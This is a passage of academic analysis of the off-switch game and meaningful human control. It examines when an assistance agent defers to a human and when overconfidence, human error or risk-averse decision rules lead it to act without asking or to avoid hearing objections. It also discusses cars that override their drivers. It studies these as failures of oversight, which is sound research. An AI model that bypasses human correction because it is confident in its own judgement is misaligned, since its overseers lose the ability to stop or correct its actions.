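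An assistance agent has an advantage over the classifier that used snow to identify wolves. If Rob's prior includes both explanations, Alice's refusals don't change their relative odds, so Rob remains uncertain between them. That uncertainty gives Rob a reason to ask Alice when a cheap hotel in the centre becomes available. Rob loses this advantage if the designer left the second explanation out of the prior.

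*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes as a working assumption the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a feature which favours an action in one case can count against it in another. Alice might count a high price against a hotel when she is on holiday, but in its favour when she wants to impress a client. The reward function in an assistance game can represent this because it may depend on any combination of features, but a simpler model that gives price one fixed weight, like the example above, cannot.

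### Why a preference may not be a reason

So far θ has described what Alice wants. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must instead track normative reasons, the facts that actually count for or against an act. He starts from the kind of case that led philosophers to theories of reasons-responsiveness. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one. If control were just acting on motivating reasons, she would be in control. On theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, she isn't, because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. These theories must therefore be about normative reasons. The tracking condition gets much of its plausibility from them, so Veluwenkamp concludes that it must be about normative reasons too.

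The basic assistance game hides this distinction because its human knows θ and chooses accordingly. θ can stand for her desires or for what she has good reason to do, and Theorem 1 applies on both readings. On the second reading, she is never wrong about what she has good reason to do, so her motivating and normative reasons always favour the same choice. Once she can be mistaken about her reasons, the right behaviour for the agent depends on the reading. An agent that serves her desires should still let her decide, while one that serves her normative reasons has cause to doubt her decision.

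Kozlovski objects that a system that tracked only normative reasons would sometimes refuse when it shouldn't. In Kozlovski's example, a gambling addict tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse to drive him. Yet it seems right for the car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. An account of tracking has to explain why the two cases differ.

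The gambler is an awkward example because he is an addict. If his desire to gamble is irresistible, he lacks guidance control on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, just as the drug addict does, and Veluwenkamp could say that the car has no reason to treat the instruction as his. The objection is more persuasive if the man could stop gambling and simply chooses badly. Even then, a defender of normative reasons can reply that a competent adult's choice of destination itself counts in favour of taking him there. On this version of the view, people's choices matter a great deal, but as one normative reason among others, including the child's interest in the college fund.

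Kozlovski also considers a practical remedy proposed by Siebert and colleagues, the "moral operational design domain". Engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated car may operate, such as particular kinds of road, and the proposal would add moral limits. One rule could forbid the car to leave the road except in an emergency, which would protect the flower bed. Another could forbid it to evaluate a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination, so it would take the gambler to the casino. In an assistance game, the first rule would remove an action from the agent's set A_R, and the second would limit what the reward function may take into account. The people who write the rules would therefore decide in advance which bad choices the car respects.

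The original account of tracking is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven held that a weapon tracks the relevant reasons of a commander who knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. She has no sufficient normative reason to make that attack, so if the weapon satisfies the tracking condition, it must be enough that it responds to the reasons that motivate her. Veluwenkamp can answer that they judged the case wrongly, but a reader who finds their verdict natural has some evidence that tracking a person's motivating reasons can be a kind of control. The argument from addiction doesn't rule this out, because it concerns people whose deliberation has failed. The commander's deliberation hasn't failed, since she could have responded to the laws of war and chose to ignore them, which is why she is culpable.

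A further gap separates preferences from choices. Spizzirri points out that someone who picks A over B may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what the system does later. The recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri connects this with David Hume's observation that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done, and argues that more records of behaviour can't close the gap. To get past it, assistance games assume that the human has a utility function and estimate it from her behaviour. Spizzirri thinks this only moves the problem, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment.

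He is right about the assumption, but it is less damaging than he suggests. Any theory of control has to stipulate which considerations count, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition leaves this to a normative judgement. In an assistance game, people can at least inspect the stipulation, because it is written into Θ, the reward function and the model of how the human chooses. But even an accurate estimate of what Alice would choose is not evidence that her choice was a good one.

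### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

Veluwenkamp's reading is a problem for the other purpose of meaningful human control, which is to make clear who is responsible when a system causes harm. Some supporters of the framework think tracking helps with this, because the people whose reasons a car responds to are the people in control of it. That works only if reasons belong to particular people. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her only because the visit will produce a certain amount of happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, because a stranger who could produce the same happiness by visiting her would have as much reason to go.

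Classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, and many other consequentialists believe that most are. Suppose they are right and a car responds perfectly to the normative reasons in a situation. Those reasons apply equally to its operator and its designer, so the car's tracking them doesn't show which of the two was in control. Motivating reasons don't have this problem, because they are made up of beliefs and desires that belong to a particular person.

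Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses for defenders of the framework. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would put them in conflict with a large part of moral philosophy. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would then lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility. The third option, which he prefers, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely entirely on tracing, the condition that somebody understands the system and her own responsibility for it.

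Baum and colleagues try to keep the connection between tracking and responsibility by appealing to roles. In their main example, an AI agent handles correspondence for a professor who runs a research group. She has reason to keep a colleague's manuscript confidential because she belongs to an institution that requires it, and reason to make time for students because she supervises them. Even if both reasons ultimately rest on considerations that apply to everyone, they enter her instructions to the agent through her roles. This makes them her reasons, so a system that tracks them is tracking her. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the framework to cases where somebody occupies such a role.

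The reply identifies whose reasons they are, but the supervisor's answerability seems to rest mostly on her role. If we know that she is the supervisor and set up the agent, we already have grounds for holding her answerable for how it treats her students, whether or not it tracks her reasons well. That is closer to Veluwenkamp's third option than Baum and colleagues allow.

An assistance game defines the reward parameter θ as the human's, so it doesn't raise the question of whose reasons θ represents. That question matters if θ represents agent-neutral reasons. Anyone with the same information would then have the same θ, and Alice would be special only because she knows it. Rob would be deferring to her as an expert, so he would have as much reason to defer to a stranger who knew θ equally well, and more reason to defer to one who knew it better. But people who want human control usually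 think the decision should be Alice's because it concerns her.

### A car that overrides its driver

A person can have reasons that conflict, and obeying one of them may mean failing another. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a simple rule for such cases, using their scale from proximal to distal reasons:

1. Respond to a proximal reason unless a more distal one conflicts with it.
2. Among the reasons that the first rule allows, respond to the most proximal.

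They illustrate it with a driver called Lucy, who is going home on a foggy winter night. Her car has an autopilot, but she distrusts technology and drives herself. The car lets her, since no more distal reason conflicts with her wish to drive. Near a dark alley it suddenly beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently round a wrecked car that she hadn't seen. If it had kept following her steering, she would probably have hit the wreck. Her intention to drive straight on conflicted with her plan to get home safely, and the car gave priority to the plan.

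The car swerves without deferring to Lucy, but it still tracks her reasons. If it had proposed to swerve and waited for permission, she might well have refused, because the road looked clear to her. Theorem 1 assumes that she knows what the action is worth to her, and here she doesn't. A car that played a full assistance game, with θ representing how much she values a safe arrival, could interpret her steering as a sign of what she had failed to see, and would also swerve. Assistance games and tracking therefore agree in this case, while deferring to her could lead to a different action.

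However, always giving distal reasons priority is too strict. Suppose Lucy wants to stop for a coffee, and stopping will make her slightly late for bed on a night when she planned to sleep well. Taken literally, the first rule forbids the stop, no matter how much she wants the coffee or how little sleep she would lose. An assistance agent would weigh her desire for coffee against the lost sleep and probably stop. The rule gives distal reasons absolute priority, while expected utility allows trade-offs between them and other reasons. If both quantities vary continuously, no real-valued utility function can represent absolute priority exactly, though one can approximate it with a very large weight.

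Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an example. They say that it favours safety over individual freedom, and that a different policy could give priority to some proximal reasons and leave users more control. They add that if the government banned manual driving as unsafe, the same rule would keep Lucy from taking the wheel in the first place, because the regulation would be more distal than her wish to drive.

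Inferring distal reasons also gives a system more chances to be wrong. A car can detect that Lucy is turning the wheel, but it has to infer why she is travelling and what she would give up to get there. In the wreck case, the inference is safe because almost nobody wants to crash. But if the car concluded from her evening routine that she needed an early night and drove her past the café, it would also be acting on an inferred distal reason, and it might be wrong. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves consider designing for distal reasons far more complex than designing for proximal ones.

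Distal reasons cause another problem when an agent performs many small actions. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a professor's AI agent declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a good reason: the slot is taken, the topic is peripheral, or the person is unfamiliar. By the end of the week, it has turned away a disproportionate number of students, because they tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked. The professor cares about supervising students and would reject this pattern if she saw it. Asking her about every meeting might not help, because she could approve each refusal for the same local reason the agent had. An assistant that asked about everything would also save her no time.

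In the off-switch game, this can't happen to a rational human, because she knows U_a. How bad it is to decline one student depends on how many others the agent has declined, so to know U_a she would have to keep track of the whole week. Assuming that she knows what an action is worth therefore means assuming that she does a lot of record-keeping, which real people delegate because they don't want to do it.

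Baum and colleagues suggest that the professor write down her distal reasons before the agent starts. This "normative agenda" would state what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it should hand a decision back to her. She would then inspect a record of its actions and revise the agenda. This resembles the teaching that CIRL predicts, in which the human gives up some immediate benefit so that the agent will understand her better later. A revision fits the formal model if it gives the agent better evidence about commitments she had all along, but not if inspecting the record has led her to change those commitments, because θ stays fixed throughout the game.

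### When reasons do not settle the choice

An assistance game uses a utility function to assign each option a number, so it presupposes that, for any two options, either one is better for the human or they are exactly equal. Many philosophers doubt that reasons always rank options so precisely. As Kozlovski reports, Joseph Raz thought that people usually have several options that would each be reasonable to take and not unreasonable to pass up. Raz's example is someone who must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. He thought it absurd to suppose that, if neither career is better, they have precisely the same value.

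A small improvement to one career shows why the two shouldn't be described as equal. If they were equal, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but most people facing that choice would still be undecided. A utility function can't reproduce this pattern, because if it gives the two careers the same number, it must give law with the extra money a higher one.

Uncertainty about θ doesn't fix the mismatch. Rob can be unsure whether Alice would be better off as a lawyer, but there is an answer under every hypothesis it considers. Spizzirri makes the general point that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Philosophers still dispute that view, so Spizzirri goes too far in claiming that it shows the assumption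 to be false. It is harder to avoid the narrower objection that, if some of Alice's choices are like Raz's example, Rob will treat those choices as reports of preferences she didn't have.

A technical alternative is to keep several objectives separate and discard an option only if another beats it on all of them. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem, because the system must still choose among the remaining options. It could use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person each time, but he thinks that asking each time doesn't scale. Asking a person is, however, the behaviour under study in the off-switch game, and at least one later version of the game includes options that the human cannot compare.

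Kozlovski describes two accounts of how people choose when their reasons don't settle the matter. On the first, the comparison is vague, and a person resolves it by choosing one of several acceptable ways to make it precise. "Balder than" might mean having fewer hairs or having more bare scalp, and once we choose a meaning we can say which of two men is balder. A designer who writes a utility function for Alice's career makes a similar choice for her, probably without telling her.

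The second account, Ruth Chang's, argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. When they are, a person can commit to one and thereby give herself a new reason that makes it the right choice for her. This would reverse the order in an assistance game, where θ exists before the human acts and her action reveals it. On Chang's view, Alice's commitment to the clarinet makes it true that she has most reason to play it, and before she commits, there is no such fact for Rob to discover.

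If Chang is right, the case for letting Alice decide is stronger in one respect than Theorem 1 suggests. Under the theorem, Rob has an incentive to defer only while her answer carries information, so an agent that already knew everything about her would gain nothing by asking. But until Alice commits to a career, Rob could not determine which one she has most reason to choose, even with complete information about her. An agent that chose for her would deprive her of the commitment that settles the question, even if it had accurately predicted her choice.

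Kozlovski uses the same considerations against the proximity scale. He suggests that if a reason's "proximity value" scores its importance, the scale relies on a unit of measurement that may not exist. He imagines an officer deciding how to respond to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. She has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and he finds it absurd to think software could compute the best answer from a number attached to each. This criticism applies only if the scale measures importance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and that position describes how closely a reason influences behaviour. Their rule can therefore rank a wish to brake against a plan to get home without a common unit of value, but it doesn't help the officer, because justice and reconciliation are about equally distal.

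One response is to have the system recognise such cases and return them to a person. Kozlovski notes that some theorists would have AI systems make no recommendation when reasons don't settle the matter, but warns that this could make the systems much less useful if such cases are common. An assistance agent would also have trouble recognising these cases, because in its model a choice that Alice's reasons don't settle looks the same as one about which it needs more data.

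### Evidence of tracking, and other people's reasons

The tracking condition requires that a system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. A record of deference would not be enough, because an agent that always stopped when someone pressed its switch might have treated each press as evidence about what the person wanted, or might have been unable to resist. Spizzirri makes a related point with a lookup table that outputs 2 for the input 1 + 1. A calculator gives the same answer, but only the calculator adds, and their outputs differ when someone enters a sum the table doesn't contain.

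A proof goes beyond a record because it covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. To use Theorem 1 to demonstrate tracking, engineers would have to show that an actual system satisfies those assumptions, such as that its objective is the human's utility and that it remains uncertain about that utility. The formalism specifies what to look for, which the philosophical definition does not. Baum and colleagues offer a more direct test, since they count an agent as tracking an agenda only if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes. Somebody could raise the priority of student meetings in the professor's agenda, run the agent on the same week of messages, and see whether more students got appointments. That would test one of the subjunctive conditionals by making its antecedent true.

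Even a complete demonstration would cover only the reasons of the one human in the game, but the tracking condition may require a system to respond to other people's reasons too. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe Lucy's neighbour John, who reaches the same wreck later that night with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and offer help, but he is tired and doesn't feel like it. When the car slows down, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disables both controls, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. It puts the victims' legally protected interest in rescue ahead of what John wants.

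Unlike Lucy, John isn't mistaken about anything relevant. He knows about the accident and what he would lose by stopping. Suppose that stopping has negative value for him overall. If his car played the off-switch game with him, it would propose to stop, he would refuse, and it would drive on. Every assumption of Theorem 1 could hold, and the car would have deferred perfectly to a rational human while failing to respond to the reasons of the people in the wreck.

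A designer could avoid this by making the reward function represent the interests of everyone on the road, or by giving the legislature the human's role in the game. Either change would produce a car that rescues the victims, but the car would no longer be an agent that serves John, and someone would have to decide whose interests to include and how to weigh them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't insist that cars should behave as John's does. They regard the choice of reasons as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree, and the mathematics of a game with one human doesn't settle it. Either deference or tracking can therefore occur without the other. Lucy's car tracks her reasons by overriding her, and a car that let John drive on would defer to him while ignoring reasons it ought to track.

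## Proofs about overconfident agents and humans who make mistakes

Theorem 1 assumes a human who always decides correctly. Real people misread proposals, press the wrong button and give careless answers when they are tired. An agent that expects such mistakes has a reason to go ahead without asking, and that reason gets stronger as the agent becomes surer of its own judgement.

Human mistakes and agent overconfidence damage different parts of reasons-responsiveness. If the human and the agent together form one mechanism, it loses receptivity when the human misjudges the action. It loses reactivity when the agent stops waiting for her decision, because the action then happens even if she recognises a good reason to stop it.

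### An agent that is certain

Suppose the agent is certain that an action is worth u to the human. Its belief contains only one value, so the definition of Δ needs no averaging:

Δ = π(u) · u − max{u, 0}

If u is positive, the agent's best alternative is to act, and Δ equals −u · (1 − π(u)). If u is negative, its best alternative is to switch itself off, and Δ equals −|u| · π(u). In both cases, the expected loss from deferring is the amount at stake multiplied by the probability that she decides wrongly. Δ is therefore never positive, and it is zero only if she never errs. So, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in Corollary 1, deferring is optimal for an agent certain of the human's preferences only if she is rational.

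If Rob is certain that a booking is worth 30 to Alice, but thinks she would mistakenly refuse it once in a thousand times, deferring to her lowers the expected value by 0.03. Even this small loss is enough to make Rob book without asking, because it expects no benefit from deferring. If Alice never made mistakes, deferring would only match the expected value of booking without asking.

The corollary applies to any agent that is certain, including one that is wrong. If the booking would harm Alice, she would be right to refuse it, but Rob would still have no reason to wait for her refusal. The pair has then lost reactivity. Rob alone has also lost receptivity, because Bayesian updating multiplies prior probabilities, so no evidence can raise one that starts at zero.

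### Weighing confidence against error

Most agents will not be fully certain, and most people err only some of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a person as noisily rational, meaning she errs at random but less often when more is at stake. The probability that she allows the action is π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β)), where U_a is the action's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she allows an action worth 10 to her 73% of the time and one worth 30 about 95% of the time. As β approaches zero, she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit, her decisions approach coin tosses.

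Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer to such a person. It holds for any smooth approval curve but assumes that the agent's belief about U_a is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

1. The value of deferring is E[π(U_a) · U_a], which equals μ · E[π] plus the covariance between her decision and U_a.
2. The covariance is the integral of π(u)(u − μ)p(u), where p is the density of the agent's belief. For a normal density, (u − μ)p(u) = −σ²p′(u). Integrating by parts then gives σ² · E[π′], where π′ is the slope of her approval curve.
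3. If μ is zero or more, the agent's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from μ · E[π] leaves −μ · (1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she switches the agent off.
4. If μ is negative, the best alternative is shutdown, which is worth 0. That leaves −|μ| · E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she allows the action.
5. In both cases, the probability is that of her overruling what the agent would have done alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a correction, C. Therefore

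Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The published proofs of Corollary 1 and Theorem 2 attach some of these expressions to the wrong sign of U_a or μ, but both results are correct.

"Correction" includes occasions when she overrules the agent by mistake. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions depend on what the action is worth to her. The second term is what it would lose if she overruled it at random equally often. If her approval curve slopes downward on average, so that she tends to allow the worse actions, Δ is negative and the agent never defers. If μ is zero, the agent loses nothing by being overruled at random, so it defers to anyone whose curve slopes upward on average, however slightly.

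A numerical example shows how much depends on the agent's confidence. Suppose Alice's impression of a proposal is its true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, and she allows the proposal if her impression is zero or more. Her approval curve is then Φ(U_a/10), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let φ be the normal density and let s = √(σ² + 10²). The average approval rate is Φ(μ/s) and the average slope is φ(μ/s)/s. For an agent that expects the action to be worth 10:

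| | σ = 20 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's probability that the action is bad | 31% | 2% |
| Agent's probability that Alice will refuse | 33% | 19% |
| σ² × average slope | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| μ × probability of refusal | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Δ | 3.2 | −1.3 |
| Agent's decision | defer | act |

Alice is the same in both columns. The confident agent expects her to refuse nearly a fifth of the time but sees only about a 1 in 44 chance that the action is bad, so it regards most of her refusals as mistakes. It would start to defer if its standard deviation rose to about 10.7.

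Suppose the action's true value to Alice is −30. She would refuse it 99.9% of the time, because she very rarely makes an error that large. The confident agent acts anyway, because −30 lies eight standard deviations below the mean of its belief. Her receptivity is almost perfect here, but the pair has no reactivity. Nozick's second conditional, that the agent would have done something else if her reasons had been different, therefore fails even though she would have been an excellent guide.

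Whether the agent should have asked depends on how much uncertainty its evidence warranted. If the evidence warranted a standard deviation of 20, the agent is overconfident, and not asking leaves Alice worse off by 3.2 on average. If it warranted 5, asking would have left her worse off by 1.3. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from one refusal to defer whether it was overconfident. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists calibrated uncertainty among the conditions for deference, along with a human whose interventions are sufficiently rational signals. In Theorem 2, any wide enough belief produces deference, calibrated or not. But the belief must be calibrated for the agent's choice between deferring and acting to be good for the human.

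Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate justified confidence with an autonomous car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school, and if something were wrong with its driving, the child could hardly understand the problem or respond to it. The argument depends on her limited capacity to reason, and they add that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

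The toddler already lacks receptivity, so ignoring her decisions about the driving removes little rational control. The car may still track the reasons of the parents who sent her, much as Lucy's car tracked her plan to get home while overriding her steering. However, Theorem 2 uses the agent's estimate of how error-prone the human is, so a car that wrongly judged a competent adult to be as error-prone as a toddler would hide the switch from him too.

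A single measure of error-proneness is also crude, because people judge some proposals more accurately than others. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) argues that a user's response depends on what she can reliably evaluate, and that an assistant should infer both what she can evaluate and what she prefers. For example, a toddler in a car can reliably tell whether she feels sick but can't assess a lane change.

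### Misleading answers

In Neth's version of the hotel example, Alice has a fixed probability ε of rejecting a hotel she would like and the same probability of approving one she would dislike. The effect on deference follows from G, the expected gain from good bookings, and L, the expected loss from bad ones, as in the proof of Theorem 1.

1. Booking at once is worth G − L, as before.
2. Deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, because Alice lets through only part of the gain and fails to stop part of the loss.
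3. Deferring is therefore better than booking at once if ε is less than L/(G + L).

This threshold applies when Rob expects the booking to be good and would otherwise book. If Rob expects it to be bad, Rob would otherwise do nothing, and the threshold is G/(G + L).

When Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. The threshold is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, so Rob books without asking if Alice errs more often than that. In the less confident case, where the utility lies between −40 and 60, G is 18 and L is 8. Rob then defers unless Alice errs more than 8/26 of the time, or about 31%. If G and L were equal, Rob would defer to anyone who is right more than half the time. If Rob were certain that the booking was good, L and the threshold would both be zero, as in Corollary 1.

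Neth notes that some readers may find an error rate above 1% too pessimistic, but any rate above zero can make Rob stop deferring if Rob is confident enough. For example, if Rob believes the utility lies between −1 and 99, it stops deferring when Alice misleads it more than about once in 10,000 answers.

These figures depend on Neth's assumption that Alice is as likely to err about a superb hotel as about a mediocre one. A noisily rational Alice makes most of her mistakes about hotels she barely likes or dislikes, where mistakes do little harm. The 90% confident Rob would keep deferring to her until she erred about 8% of the time, rather than 1.2%. Even so, an assistant could easily serve someone who errs more than 8% of the time.

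Neth gives several reasons why Alice's answers might mislead Rob, and they lead to different failures. If Rob mishears a "no" as a "yes" over a noisy channel, Alice has recognised her reasons correctly but the pair acts against them, which is a failure of reactivity. If she deceives herself about what she wants, receptivity fails because she doesn't recognise her reasons. She might also lie, recognising her reasons but hiding them from Rob.

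A designer could restore deference by building Rob to assume that people never mislead it. Neth doubts that anyone would use such an agent for important work, since many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, need an accurate model of human psychology.

### Listening without obeying

Rob's refusal to defer in Neth's example is compatible with Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. With an error rate of 2%, the option to hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself would be worth 40 to Rob, the same as booking at once. Deferring is worth only 39.68 because it commits Rob to her answer.

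What Rob would do with the information is striking. If Alice says no, the probability that she would like the hotel falls from 90% to about 16%. Rob now thinks she probably doesn't want it, but booking still has a positive expected value, because she would gain 45 on average if the refusal was a mistake and lose only 5 on average if it wasn't:

0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 ≈ 2.8

So Rob books. Whenever Rob prefers booking at once to deferring, it would also book after hearing a no, because the advantage of booking at once equals the probability of a no times the expected value of the booking given a no.

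Rob itself is receptive here, because its belief changes sharply and correctly. The pair is not reactive, because Alice's refusal does not affect the booking. The agoraphobic who stays indoors also fails to act on a reason he recognises, but he thinks he ought to help, whereas Rob thinks it ought to book and does so.

An agent might also prefer not to hear Alice's answer. Neth's cases of this rational information aversion include the agent mentioned earlier, which maximises expected utility but is not certain to update correctly. Other cases come from more cautious decision theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. Under Buchak's theory, an agent evaluates an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well.

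Suppose the weight is the square of the probability, and a booking is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Alice. Booking at once is worth −10 + 0.5² × 20 = −5, so Rob would do nothing, which is worth 0. Now suppose Alice's answer is right 80% of the time. Rob would book after a yes, because booking would then be worth −10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8. But before she answers, the plan of booking only after a yes has a 10% chance of −10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 10. Its risk-weighted value is

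−10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3

Rob therefore prefers not to ask. For him, the 10% chance that a mistaken yes will lead to a bad booking outweighs the benefits, although an agent that maximised expected utility would value the same answer at 3. If Alice were always right, asking would be worth 2.5 and this Rob would ask too. In this example, a cautious decision rule prevents deference only when the human can make mistakes.

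Neth also mentions agents that use ranges of probabilities because their evidence doesn't support exact ones. If they dislike ambiguity, they too can prefer to avoid information. A referee suggested that designers could simply not build agents with these decision rules. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want agents that share their attitudes, so giving up such agents would be a real loss. An agent that avoids asking loses receptivity, because it never gets the evidence that could change its mind.

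### Should an agent obey someone who errs?

Neth accepts the objection that an agent that might be misled shouldn't always defer, provided the agent's prior is reasonable. If Rob has good evidence that Alice would enjoy the hotel and knows that she often misreads its messages, a good assistant in Rob's position might ignore an occasional refusal. But designers turned to the off-switch game because they couldn't write down a correct reward function, and Neth argues that writing down a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard. If Alice never errs, a poor prior does no harm as long as it allows U_a to be positive or negative. Once she can err, the prior determines whether Rob will defer to her, and a strange enough prior could lead Rob to override her on something important.

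Neth is right that the prior now matters, but he may overstate how much the designer has to get right. To make Rob defer to someone who errs 5% of the time, the designer has to give it a belief under which L is at least one nineteenth of G. That is much easier than describing Alice's preferences correctly, and an engineer could check it without knowing what she likes. Keeping the condition satisfied is harder. As Rob observes Alice, its belief narrows, and L can shrink faster than G until even a low error rate is enough to end deference. This does Alice no harm on average if Rob has learned correctly, but if it has learned the wrong thing, she may lose the ability to correct it.

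Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident in the plan and suspects that people's answers might be misleading, it may carry out the plan without asking. Neth concludes that even rare failures of deference could be catastrophic, and he sees no good reason to expect them to be rare. The danger is smaller if the humans are noisily rational, because they would seldom err about something so important and Rob would know this. But their reliability would not help if Rob were so confident that it gave almost no weight to the possibility that they would object.

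### Careless and cautious supervisors

Neth gives Alice a single error rate, which doesn't distinguish wrongly refusing a good action from wrongly allowing a bad one. Wängberg and colleagues treat these mistakes separately. They also drop the assumptions of a normally distributed belief and a logistic approval curve, which they consider unrealistic. They prove that the agent's best move depends only on the five numbers in their general formula for deferring, two of which are the human's chances of deciding correctly about a good action and about a bad one.

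In terms of G and L, let e₊ be the probability that Alice refuses a good booking and e₋ the probability that she allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth (1 − e₊)G − e₋L. (A misprint in their main theorem puts the probability of a correct decision in the last term, but their proof has it right.) Deferring is better than booking at once if

(1 − e₋)L > e₊G

so the losses she prevents must exceed the gains she blocks.

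When an agent is already confident, the gains Alice might block are much larger, so it can bypass a careful supervisor and defer to a negligent one. Suppose Alice catches every bad hotel but also refuses 2% of the good ones. At 90% confidence, Rob expects her to prevent a loss of 0.5 and block a gain of 0.81, so it books without her. If she instead never refuses a good hotel but catches only one bad one in ten, she prevents a loss of just 0.05 but blocks no gain, so Rob defers to her.

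In the extreme case, Alice approves everything. Deferring to her then has the same value for Rob as booking at once, so he may still ask. Alice is then like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's operator who presses a button by reflex. The pair is still reactive, because Rob carries out every decision she makes, but neither of them recognises any reasons. An auditor who saw Rob wait for permission every time could not tell from that whether the pair was tracking Alice's reasons.

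Wängberg and colleagues also treat the human as a player in the game rather than a fixed pattern of errors. They model an error-prone person as someone who maximises her true utility with some probability and otherwise maximises its opposite. She may err because her preferences are inconsistent or because she has too little time, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds. They regard the game as non-cooperative because an agent that is trying to serve her can still conflict with her if it distrusts her judgement.

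With one agent, a higher error rate always makes deferring less attractive, since Δ falls by G + L for each unit of ε, but this need not hold with two agents. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies pairs of agents that can each act or ask the human to choose. In one example, the agents don't know whether they are playing a game in which each has a best move whatever the other does, or one in which each agent's best move depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs about which game it is, one agent becomes more likely to ask for supervision as the human becomes less rational. So with several agents, more frequent deference need not indicate a more reliable human. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and report it for a particular pair of games, so it is unclear how common it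 is.

### Learning from a person with limited judgement

The agents considered so far start with a belief about U_a, and the models leave out how they formed it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) criticise Wängberg and colleagues for this, because an assistance agent is supposed to learn what people want from their behaviour. They also find it counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. This second criticism has little effect on the results, because when she has only two options, the only mistake she can make is to choose the worse one.

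In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one, who then acts. Here the message is a list of the human's choices, such as choosing one amount of butter over another for her risotto. The agent uses these choices to form a probability distribution over her possible utility functions. It can then replace her best recipe so far with a new one, keep the current one, or defer to her.

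Benavoli and colleagues reach the same result as Theorem 1 for a rational human. If she makes random errors and the agent is certain of her utility, deferring is never optimal. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to an error-prone human but not sufficient, because the agent must still compare the expected payoffs. If the value of the existing recipe is known, their formula for deferring becomes the formula used in the earlier example with standard deviations of 20 and 5.

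Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and a message of 30 noisy preferences. An agent that kept only the single best-fitting utility function never deferred. Agents that used any of three approximations to the full distribution sometimes did, and the differences between these approximations were small. They conclude that designers shouldn't estimate human utility with models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as standard neural networks. The simulations illustrate the proof rather than adding independent evidence for it, and the lesson applies to point estimates from any kind of model. An agent with a point estimate learns from her 30 choices, but afterwards it has no reason to defer to her decision about the new recipe.

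The signalling model is also relevant to Neth's worry about lying. Benavoli and colleagues find that the human does best by reporting her preferences honestly, because she and the agent share a payoff. A person who understands the game and cares only about its payoff therefore has no motive to mislead, though she may still deceive herself or the agent may mishear her. If sending messages lowers the human's utility, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human, because this loss breaks the tie in Corollary 1. Benavoli and colleagues advise anyone who values the off switch not to penalise the agent for asking.

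Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person who makes no random errors but says "I can't choose" when the difference between two options' utilities is below a certain limit. If the agent knows her utilities exactly, deferring is worse than the alternatives when the difference is below this limit and ties with the best of them otherwise. If the agent is uncertain, the result also depends on how it evaluates "I can't choose", which yields a pair of possible payoffs, each reduced by a small penalty. A cautious agent considers the lower payoff and a permissive one the higher. The damage is limited because the human's receptivity fails only for differences she can't detect.

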